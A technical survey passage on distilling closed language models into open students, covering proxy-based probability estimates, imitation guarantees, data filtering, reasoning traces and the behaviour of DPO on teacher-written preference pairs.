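Here $\pi_p$ is the proxy, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of its log-probabilities over the data, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reply with average log-probability gets a weight of 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation below average gets 0.27. The weight is a rough guide to fit, because a low value may mean that the proxy is wrong about GPT-4 or that GPT-4 happened to choose unusual wording, and a single sample isn't enough to distinguish them. The formula also doesn't adjust for length, so it tends to give long replies less weight.

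| What the Llama-2-7B student learned from | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat's text and probabilities | 51.27 |
| GPT-4's text, plus a proxy not aligned with GPT-4 | 52.82 |
| GPT-4's text alone | 53.66 |
| The aligned proxy's text and probabilities, without GPT-4's text | 53.84 |
| GPT-4's text, plus the aligned proxy (Proxy-KD) | 56.78 |

An unaligned proxy slightly lowered scores overall, while an aligned one raised them by about three points. The older Llama-1-7B student also improved on average, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 45.21 to 41.88.

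These gains show that the proxy's probabilities were useful for training, but not that they match GPT-4's. The student also benefited from the knowledge of the proxy itself, a 70-billion-parameter model. The proxy remained well behind GPT-4 after alignment, scoring 78 against 92 on grade-school mathematics problems, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that gaps between the two models' distributions persisted.

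GrayKD does not use a large proxy. Lim and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to write two or three rationales for each of about 12,500 questions with human-written answers. The prompt included the answer and any earlier rationales, so that each new rationale would add something different. After a warm-up on GPT-4o-mini's text, the student ran in two modes with shared parameters. In teacher mode, small added encoders fed it the rationales, and it learned to predict both the human answers and GPT-4o-mini's outputs. In student mode, it received only the question and learned to match the probabilities from teacher mode. The developer discards the encoders after training.

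With three rationales, GrayKD raised the student's average Rouge-L score to 27.64, compared with 23.59 for training on GPT-4o-mini's text alone. Giving all three encoders the same rationale still produced 26.50, so most of the gain doesn't come from variety among the rationales. When Lim and colleagues ran Proxy-KD with a 1.7-billion-parameter proxy, the score reached only 23.92, so Proxy-KD's benefit seems to depend on a strong proxy or plenty of data.

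Teacher mode's probabilities come from a 360-million-parameter model that is given an explanation of the answer and was trained partly to predict human answers. GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for the question alone could be quite different, so Lim and colleagues go too far in describing teacher mode as approximating GPT-4o-mini's distribution.

All surrogates are also trained on text the teacher wrote, so two surrogates can assign similar probabilities to that text but different ones to a student's mistakes, which the teacher rarely or never makes. Small errors also compound. A surrogate whose log-probabilities are too high by 0.05 nats per token is off by 10 nats after 200 tokens, a factor of about 22,000 in probability, and any importance weight that uses that probability is wrong by the same factor. A developer could check a surrogate against a closed model that returns some log-probabilities,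 but only on that model's own replies.

### Why published token probabilities can be hard to use

Models split text into tokens differently. Suppose the teacher has a single token for "tomorrow", while the student writes the word as "tom" and "orrow". The student's probability for "tom" also covers words like "tomato" and "tombstone". To build a target for "tom", the developer would have to add up the teacher's probabilities for all text beginning with those letters, and a list of the top 20 tokens may omit some of it. Ordinary white-box distillation avoids the problem by requiring a shared tokeniser, which Lim and colleagues note is rare among modern models.

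When two models use different tokenisers, their probabilities for complete replies are easier to compare than those for individual tokens. Both models give a probability to the same reply, however they split it, and the alternative ways of splitting it usually add little to its total probability. OpenAI's log-probability entries include each token's bytes, so a developer can also align the two models wherever their token boundaries coincide. A surrogate avoids the mismatch if it uses the student's tokeniser, as in both Proxy-KD and GrayKD.

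### Which quantities can be recovered?

| Quantity | Can a developer recover it from a closed teacher? |
|---|---|
| How often replies have some feature, such as a refusal | Yes, by counting, at the same cost as for a first token |
| Probability of a common first token | Yes, if the draws are independent |
| Probability of the next token deep in a reply | No, unless the API continues a given prefix or returns log-probabilities |
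| Probability of a long reply that the teacher wrote | Only if the API returns log-probabilities and the model did not reason first |
| Probability of a long reply that the student wrote | No; a surrogate gives a guess with an unknown error |
| Ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's | Not exactly, though a discriminator trained to tell their replies apart can estimate it |

A developer can reduce forward KL using only stored replies, but can't measure how much is left without also knowing the teacher's entropy. Entropy measures how varied the teacher's replies are, and it depends on the hidden log-probabilities.

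## What does plain imitation still guarantee?

Supervised fine-tuning on stored replies has the same guarantee whether the teacher is closed or open, because the proof doesn't use the probabilities that a closed service withholds. The student's distribution approaches the behaviour distribution $\mu$ if there are enough replies, the student can represent the teacher, and the test prompts resemble the training prompts. In practice, at least one of these conditions often isn't met.

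### Why the loss needs only samples

Forward KL from $\mu$ to the student has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\log \mu(y \mid x)]}_{-H(\mu)} \;\underbrace{-\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]}_{L(\theta)}$$

The first part is minus the entropy of $\mu$, and the second is the fine-tuning loss $L(\theta)$, which a developer can estimate from the stored replies. The first part doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the parameters that minimise $L(\theta)$ also minimise the KL divergence. Statisticians call minimising this loss maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

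*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same loss by treating each sampled reply as if it held all of the teacher's probability. This is crude for a single prompt, but random draws average out over many prompts. The original 2016 version of sequence-level distillation lacked this property because it searched for the teacher's most likely reply and trained the student only on that.

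Rearranged, the equation shows why a developer with a closed teacher can't tell how much error is left:

$$L(\theta) = H(\mu) + \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The developer sees only the total loss, which combines the teacher's randomness with the student's error. Suppose a teacher answers a question "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time, while the student says "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%. The loss is 0.592 nats, of which 0.500 is the teacher's randomness and 0.092 is the student's error. If the teacher always answers "Yes", a student that says "Yes" about 55% of the time has nearly the same loss, but all of it is error. For one-word answers, the developer could tell these cases apart by counting how often the teacher gives each answer. Counting doesn't work for long replies because they almost never repeat.

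The loss can still rank two students tested on the same held-out replies, because the teacher's entropy cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. It can't rank students trained and tested on different data. Yan and colleagues sampled 50,000 mathematical responses from the open model gpt-oss-120b at a temperature of 0.6 and 50,000 at 1.0, then trained a student with 4 billion parameters on each set. The low-temperature student reached a lower training loss because its training replies were less varied and therefore easier to predict, but it scored 1.4 points lower on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 4.2 points lower on AIME 2025.

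### Do errors compound with length?

The traditional worry about imitation is that small mistakes compound. Suppose a student picks a wrong token 0.1% of the time while its text still resembles the teacher's, and every token after the first mistake is wrong. On average, about 19 tokens of a 200-token reply are then wrong, and about 71 of a 400-token reply, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong tokens. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that this growth can happen.

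Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revisited the problem for the loss that language models use. Behaviour cloning is what researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning call plain imitation. In the table, $R$ is the highest total score a reply can earn, $\ell$ is its length and $n$ is the number of stored replies. $C$ is the logarithm of the number of students that training could choose among, plus a small term for the chance that the bound fails.

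| Analysis | Teacher | Score the student may lose, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Older bound, training on the count of wrong tokens | Deterministic | $R\,\ell\,C/n$ |
| Foster and colleagues, log loss | Deterministic | $R\,C/n$ |
| Foster and colleagues, log loss | Random | $R\sqrt{C/n}$ |

If a judge gives the whole reply a single grade, $R$ is fixed and the newer bounds do not depend on length. $R$ grows with length if each token is scored separately, which makes the older bound quadratic in length.

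The proof for a deterministic teacher uses the fact that student and teacher write identical text until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is writing. The student scores lower than the teacher by at most $R$ times that chance, which training on the teacher's replies directly reduces.

A language model that samples its tokens is a random teacher, so the third row applies, and halving the lost score takes four times as many replies. The bound is far too loose to serve as a numerical estimate. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has a $C$ of about 78 billion if every setting of those parameters counts as a candidate. With 200,000 replies, the bound would allow a loss hundreds of times the highest possible score. It is still useful because it shows that reply length need not matter, provided the student uses the same parameters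 at every position, as transformers do.

Foster and colleagues tested this with teachers they had trained themselves, and gave each student the same architecture as its teacher. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer episodes did not noticeably widen the gap between student and teacher. The gap did grow with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the teacher needing a more complex network for longer sequences.

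They also prove that if the student can represent the teacher, querying the teacher on the student's own outputs can't improve these bounds in general. The argument for on-policy training therefore has to rest mainly on students that can't represent the teacher, or on special features of the task.

### When the conditions fail

A small student of a frontier model almost certainly can't represent its teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can then compound as replies get longer. They measure the gap between student and teacher by squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never overlap. If the best available student is at distance $\varepsilon^2$ from the teacher, next-token training on replies of $\ell$ tokens can produce one at a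 distance proportional to $\varepsilon^2 \ell$, up to roughly the maximum. With an $\varepsilon^2$ of 0.001, replies of 1,000 tokens are long enough for the gap to get that large.

The samples alone contain enough information to avoid the problem, but the known method for extracting that information takes too much computation to run. Rohatgi and colleagues have a practical fix that limits the growth in error in the worst cases, but it requires the teacher's probability at each step, so a developer with a closed teacher loses that guarantee.

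Closure also raises the amount of data needed. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, studied a student that learns a table of probabilities for a fixed set of inputs and outputs. For 100 inputs with 1,000 possible outputs each, and an error of 0.01, their rates give the following sample sizes, leaving out constants:

| What the teacher reveals | Samples needed |
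|---|---|
| The output alone | 1 billion |
| The output and its probability | 10 million |
| The probability of every possible output | 10,000 |

The difference is smaller when the teacher is nearly deterministic, as language models often are in the middle of a word or a set phrase. Having the teacher's probabilities doesn't automatically help. Zhao and Zhu show that weighting the usual loss by each sampled output's probability trains the student to match the rescaled square of the teacher's distribution, which makes the teacher's most likely outputs even more likely.

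The guarantee doesn't extend to unfamiliar prompts. In the GPT-5-Chat experiment by Chi and colleagues, plain imitation raised Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's score from 50.0 to 50.6 on held-out prompts from the training collection. On three other prompt sets, its score fell on two (from 49.1 to 48.2 and from 50.0 to 49.7) and stayed at 49.4 on the third. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started lower, improved on all three.

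### What filtering changes

Developers rarely train on everything a teacher writes. If $a(x,y)$ is 1 for the replies they keep and 0 for those they discard, the student learns from

$$\mu'(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the share of replies to prompt $x$ that pass. The guarantee still holds, but for $\mu'$ instead of $\mu$. If a service refuses a borderline request 30% of the time and the developer deletes the refusals, the ideal student never refuses it. A filter for politeness likewise removes the teacher's blunt replies, including those where bluntness was useful.

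*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual filter for reasoning data, which keeps a solution only if its final answer matches the known one. The filtered data can be a better target than the teacher itself, because a teacher that is right 60% of the time yields data with only correct final answers. But filtering also shifts the mix toward easy problems. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of easy problems, which the teacher solves 95% of the time, and hard ones, which it solves 5% of the time. With one attempt at each, hard problems make up only 5% of what remains. Developers can compensate by sampling hard problems more often. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that choosing difficult examples with varied reasoning strategies worked better than choosing at random.

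A correct solution may still be poor training data if the student model can't use its intermediate steps, and checking the final answer doesn't detect this problem. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests for it by giving the student part of a verified solution and measuring how often it can finish the rest.

### The False Promise study

The best-known test of the practice, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on responses from the closed model ChatGPT. Its broad data set combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with Discord bots. A second set contained 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

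Crowd workers compared the students with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and rated about 70% of the best students' outputs as equal or better. The factual scores were much worse:

| Student | Before imitation | After broad data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad imitation lowered factual accuracy. Training on a much smaller set of examples resembling the test closed more than half of the gap between the larger student and ChatGPT, which scored 31.

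The students did learn style from the broad data. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model did so 13% of the time and the student with the most data 81%. A second ChatGPT reply to the same prompt contained a list 83% of the time, so the student had almost reached the limit set by ChatGPT's own randomness. Developers can estimate this limit for any closed teacher and any countable feature by sampling more than one reply to each prompt. The students' output also became less toxic.

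Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of imitating closed ones. Their evidence supports this for the weak base models and general chat data of early 2023, but later work on reasoning showed that imitation can transfer much more than style.

### What reasoning traces changed

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, trained on replies with full reasoning traces from DeepSeek's own open model, solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems. A Qwen model of the same size trained by large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47.0%, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). By January 2026, Yan and colleagues had trained a 4-billion-parameter student that scored 88.5%, using 448,000 samples from gpt-oss-120b. But their method went beyond plain imitation, and one part of it requires an open teacher because it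 compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's.

Traces make the task easier for a student to represent, because it can learn a sequence of small steps instead of a jump from question to answer, but the amount of data still matters. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter student trained on the small, curated s1K set scored 74% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 10% on the harder AIME. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on far more traces, scored 88% and 37%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data volume, since DeepSeek started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics.

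These gains are harder to get from closed teachers, which rarely show their full reasoning. A student trained only on the final replies has to produce similar text without the long reasoning that preceded it. Partial reasoning may be worse than none. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained on full visible reasoning completed 41.5% of web tasks. Removing the reasoning lowered the rate to 33.6%, while cutting each passage of reasoning off after 250 characters lowered it to 26.8%.

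### The cost of copying a teacher's style

A closed teacher's text mixes its decisions with its writing style, and ordinary fine-tuning teaches the student both. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, separated the two using the closed model GPT-5.5 and small open-weight students that operate a web browser. At each step, the student writes its reasoning, a plan and a memory note before it acts.

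The first stage was plain imitation of GPT-5.5's successful runs. A Qwen 3.5 student with 4 billion parameters completed 1.0% of tasks before training, 9.7% after learning the actions alone and 29.8% after learning the full responses, so the teacher's written reasoning helped. GPT-5.5 itself completed 70.9%. Longer training on the same data didn't help a 9-billion-parameter student, which stayed near 25%.

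Next, GPT-5.5 rewrote the steps of the student's failed runs from the first mistake onward. Ishmam and Marino measured how unfamiliar this text was by its perplexity under the student:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the student was certain of every token. Perplexity is calculated from only the student's probabilities, so it works with a closed teacher. GPT-5.5's corrections had several times the perplexity of the student's own steps, and up to ten times in the reasoning. The corrected actions were much less surprising and made up only a few percent of the training loss, so the student was mostly trained to match unfamiliar reasoning text.

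They then asked GPT-5.5 to write its corrections in the student's style without changing its decisions, and included three samples of the student's writing in the prompt.

| Who made the correction, and in whose style | Tasks completed by the 4B student |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, in its own style | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.5, in the student's style | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, then reworded by the student | 25.9% |
| The student alone | 24.3% |

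The 8.1-point gain from style is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. All four students trained with a loss that gives more weight to the reasoning that most affects the action, so the result may differ under ordinary fine-tuning. Letting the student reword the corrections seems to have damaged their content. The choice of teacher mattered about as much as style did. With the same prompts and style samples, corrections from Claude Opus 5 produced a student that completed 33.3% of tasks.

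## Which guarantees of preference optimisation depend on who wrote the responses?

DPO can train on preference pairs from any author, because its loss uses the probabilities of the student and the reference model but not those of the model that wrote the responses. However, DPO has the same optimal student whoever wrote the pairs only if a consistent judge labelled them, they cover every response the student might give, and the student can represent the ideal solution. Pairs that always have a closed teacher's response on the chosen side can violate all three conditions.

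### Where the DPO loss comes from

DPO starts from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer trains a reward model $r(x,y)$ to score responses, then trains the student to earn high scores without moving too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away, so a small $\beta$ lets the student move further. The best solution has a known form:

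$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

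They combined this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard description of choices between two options. It assumes that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. A reward difference of 1, for example, means that the judge picks the better response 73% of the time. Two responses to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels in the subtraction. Let $\rho_\theta(y)$ be the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is above 1 if the student gives a response more probability than the reference model does. Putting the student in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the judge's choices gives the DPO loss:

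$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\beta\log\rho_\theta(y)$ is the student's implicit reward. When training begins, the student and the reference model are identical, so the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of a chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$.

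The behaviour distribution $\mu$ doesn't appear inside the loss. It only determines which pairs go into the average.

### The reference model and its repair

In the standard DPO recipe, the reference model writes both responses and people then label them. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public data sets instead, and adapted the recipe for that case. If the model that wrote the data is available, it becomes the reference model. If it isn't, the developer first fine-tunes a model on the chosen responses and uses that as the reference. They claim only that this fine-tuning reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the true source of the data.

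The repair works with a closed teacher because it needs only text. It is plain imitation and has the same limits, and it fits the reference model to only one response in each pair. SODA's reference model, for example, had learned from the teacher's responses but not from the rejected ones. Zephyr departed further from the recipe, because its reference model had learned from a different data set from the one that supplied the pairs.

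### When authorship doesn't matter

Suppose the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with one fixed reward, whoever wrote the responses. Labels of this kind are honest in the sense that matters here. If the judge prefers the first response in a pair with probability $p$, and the student's implicit rewards predict a probability of $q$, the expected loss on that pair is

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

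The expected loss on each pair is lowest when $q = p$. Changing $\mu$ makes a pair more or less common, which changes its weight in the average but not the best value of $q$. A student that agrees with the judge on every pair minimises every term at once, so the weights make no difference. If the labels are honest and every possible pair can appear in the data, $\pi^*$ is the only solution. DPO then has the same optimum whether the responses come from GPT-5-Chat or from the student itself, although reaching it would take far more data with some sources.

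The argument requires a student that can agree with the judge on every pair, but real models have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that in this case DPO produces a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears.

Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, all equally likely under the reference model. The student has one adjustable parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. With $\beta = 10$, if all three comparisons are equally common, DPO makes the second response, which is the best, the most likely, and the average reward rises from 2.00 to 2.01. If nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO makes the first response the most likely, and the average reward falls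 to 1.97. In both cases, the judge is equally faithful to the rewards and the pairs cover every response. A teacher that often writes one kind of answer and rarely another could shift the result in the same way.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, with extra variables that absorb the part of the reward the student can't represent. In their tests on language models, it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

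### What partial coverage leaves open

Missing responses cause a different problem. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, but the data compare only A and B, and an honest judge prefers A 75% of the time. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.45 each and C a probability of 0.10. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the odds of A to B are three times what they were under the reference model. Many students satisfy this:

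| Model | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Student that leaves C alone | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.562 | 0.12 |
| Student that drops C | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.24 |
| Student that mostly writes C | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.900 | 0.562 | 1.77 |

Nothing in the data is a reason to prefer one of these students to another, although C could be an excellent answer or a dangerous one. The RLHF objective would distinguish them, because it penalises the whole distance from the reference model and assigns C a reward. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO loses this protection because its loss also follows from a version of RLHF that penalises movement away from the reference model only on responses in the data set.

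*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses an extreme case that resembles many real data sets. In this case, each response appears in only one pair, with one label, and the student can adjust each response's probability separately. The loss then keeps falling as the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero. The probabilities of the chosen responses need only stay above zero, so nearly all the probability can go to text that never appears in the data. Raising $\beta$ slows the approach to such a solution but doesn't prevent it.

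Training doesn't usually go that far. Asadi and colleagues found that larger values of $\beta$ did keep a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model closer to its reference when they trained it on UltraFeedback. They suggest that DPO does little to move probability towards text very unlike the training data. The effect on unseen responses also depends on what they share with seen ones. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features that trained only on comparisons among the first 50. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. In a second simulation, with 500 responses that shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses although it had no information about their quality.

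A good response that is missing from the data may also stay rare after training. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a training step leaves the probability of an absent response unchanged. This can't hold exactly for a neural network, because its responses share parameters, but it shows that DPO has no direct signal to promote a response that was never compared.

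### How much coverage is enough?

Song and colleagues put a number on coverage. They set $\mu$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as in the original DPO recipe, and call coverage global if every student $\pi$ that training could produce satisfies

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\text{glo}}$$

Let $J(\pi)$ be the RLHF objective, meaning expected reward minus the KL penalty. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the student's implicit reward, after normalising by $Z(x)$, on responses that the reference model writes. Their theorem then limits how far DPO can fall short of the best possible student:

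$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\!\left(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The factor $C_{\text{glo}}$ appears because training controls the error on typical reference responses, while the finished student may write some responses up to $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as often as the reference model does. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001, and ignoring constants, the shortfall is at most about 0.1 when $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 10 and at most about 1 when it is 100.

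If the reference model gives some response zero probability, there is no such limit. Song and colleagues construct a student whose implicit reward is nearly right on every covered response but whose objective is minus infinity, because it puts a little probability on a response the reference model never gives. Gopalan and colleagues fairly object that DPO might never produce that student, since the construction proves only that a small reward error on covered responses does not guarantee a good objective value.

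A language model's softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is finite in principle, but it can be enormous. If the reference model gives a 200-token reply a probability of $10^{-61}$ and training could produce a student that always writes that reply, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{61}$. Developers can therefore use the theorem to judge what helps and what hurts, but not to calculate an expected loss in quality.

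Online RLHF, in which the student keeps generating responses and a reward model scores them, has a weaker requirement. Because the KL penalty applies to the student's own outputs, the student's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed $2R'/\beta$ if the reward model's scores never exceed $R'$ in size. Song and colleagues prove a similar theorem for this case that requires the reference model to cover only students within that distance.

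When a closed teacher writes the responses, the proof still works with the teacher's distribution $\mu$ in the denominator of the coverage ratio and the error measured on $\mu$'s responses. But the developer can't check the ratio, because the closed service withholds $\mu(y \mid x)$ and only the student's probabilities are available. Dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead measures the coverage of the wrong distribution. Sampling more responses helps little, because the maximum ratio depends on responses that $\mu$ rarely or never produces, and these are missing from the data. Reweighting the pairs to imitate better coverage would require the same hidden probabilities.

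Sampling settings can make the ratio infinite. A service that uses top-p sampling at 0.99 never picks the least likely tokens, so any reply containing one has zero probability under $\mu$, but a student that samples without such a cut-off can still generate it.

A developer can recover part of the guarantee by having a local model write one response in every pair. The developer can read that model's probabilities, and a similar bound holds with them in the denominator. This bound still requires an honest judge, and many pairs of this type have no judge.

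### When the label only records the author

In SODA and Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, the chosen response is always the one the closed teacher wrote. Let $\mu_T$ be the distribution of the teacher's responses and $\mu_R$ that of the rejected ones. Given two responses $a$ and $b$, one from each source, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the teacher wrote $a$:

$$\frac{\mu_T(a)\,\mu_R(b)}{\mu_T(a)\,\mu_R(b) + \mu_T(b)\,\mu_R(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mu_T(a)}{\mu_R(a)} - \log\frac{\mu_T(b)}{\mu_R(b)}\right)$$

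This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\mu_T(y \mid x)}{\mu_R(y \mid x)}$$

DPO therefore fits a reward for sounding like the teacher rather than the rejected model. The quality of the response has no part in it, except where the teacher tends to write better responses. Pan and colleagues reach the same result without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, and show that the optimum is

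$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\mu_T(y \mid x)}{\mu_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The optimum now depends on who wrote the responses, even with full support and unlimited data. If the reference model wrote the rejected responses and $\beta$ is 1, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu_R$ cancel and leave the teacher's distribution, so DPO has the same target as plain imitation.

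At a $\beta$ of 0.1, a common choice, the optimum raises the ratio to the tenth power. A response that is twice as likely under the teacher as under the reference model gets a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. An example with three responses shows how far this can take the student from its teacher:

| Response | Reference model | Teacher | Student, β = 1 | Student, β = 0.5 | Student, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
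| A | 10% | 20% | 20% | 33.2% | 96.5% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 50% | 51.9% | 3.5% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 30% | 14.9% | 0.003% |

The teacher writes A only a fifth of the time, but the student at $\beta = 0.1$ almost always writes it, because A is the response that best distinguishes the teacher from the reference model. A could be a more careful answer or just reflect a formatting habit. In Gudibande and colleagues' study, the untrained student rarely used a list on prompts that ChatGPT tended to answer with one. If lists were the only difference between the two models, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would almost always use a list on such prompts.

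The original DPO paper's repair, which first fits the reference model to the chosen responses, makes this worse. If the fit is perfect, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals $\mu_T$ before DPO begins, and any further push towards the teacher overshoots. When the rejected responses come from the student before fine-tuning, as in SODA, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ with the repair is the same as at $\beta = 0.5$ without it. In the table, this optimum gives A 33.2% instead of the teacher's 20%.

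Most training runs stop well before the optimum. Two models almost never write the same long reply, so the data contain little direct evidence about the ratio for any one response. A flexible enough student can tell the two sources apart perfectly and keep lowering its loss by making its implicit rewards larger, as in the extreme case Fisch and colleagues analysed. How far the student overshoots then depends on the learning rate and training length as well as on $\beta$.

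Some of Pan and colleagues' experiments favour using a strong teacher. Improving the chosen responses while holding the rejected ones fixed consistently improved the student, but changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that frequent high-quality responses strengthen the training signal. A frontier model is a good source of such responses, even if nobody can write down the distribution it samples from.

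### Why can the chosen response become less likely?

DPO can lower its loss while making the chosen response less probable, as long as the rejected response falls further. This happens to the student in the earlier example that mostly writes C, whose probability for A falls from 0.45 to 0.075. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls over a whole data set. It is harmless if the probability moves to other good responses.

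Their simplest experiments used one prompt and one-word answers. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained open-weight models with DPO to prefer one word to another:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
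| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Training a model to prefer one form of refusal over another could make it agree instead.

Razin and colleagues trace this to the vectors that the model uses to score each word. DPO pushes the model in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's, and words whose vectors point that way gain most. In a toy case, each word's vector is a single number for how affirmative it is, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +1, which is the direction of "Yes".

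For longer responses, they derived a similarity score from the student's internal vectors, the centred hidden embedding similarity or CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the student's hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. A high score means the student represents the two responses similarly. On subsets of UltraFeedback, training on the highest-scoring pairs lowered the chosen responses' probabilities the most, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised them. The score can be computed for text from a closed teacher because it needs only the student's hidden vectors.

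The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two open-weight chat models each write two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, then trained each model with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose which one to prefer. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on test prompts were similar.

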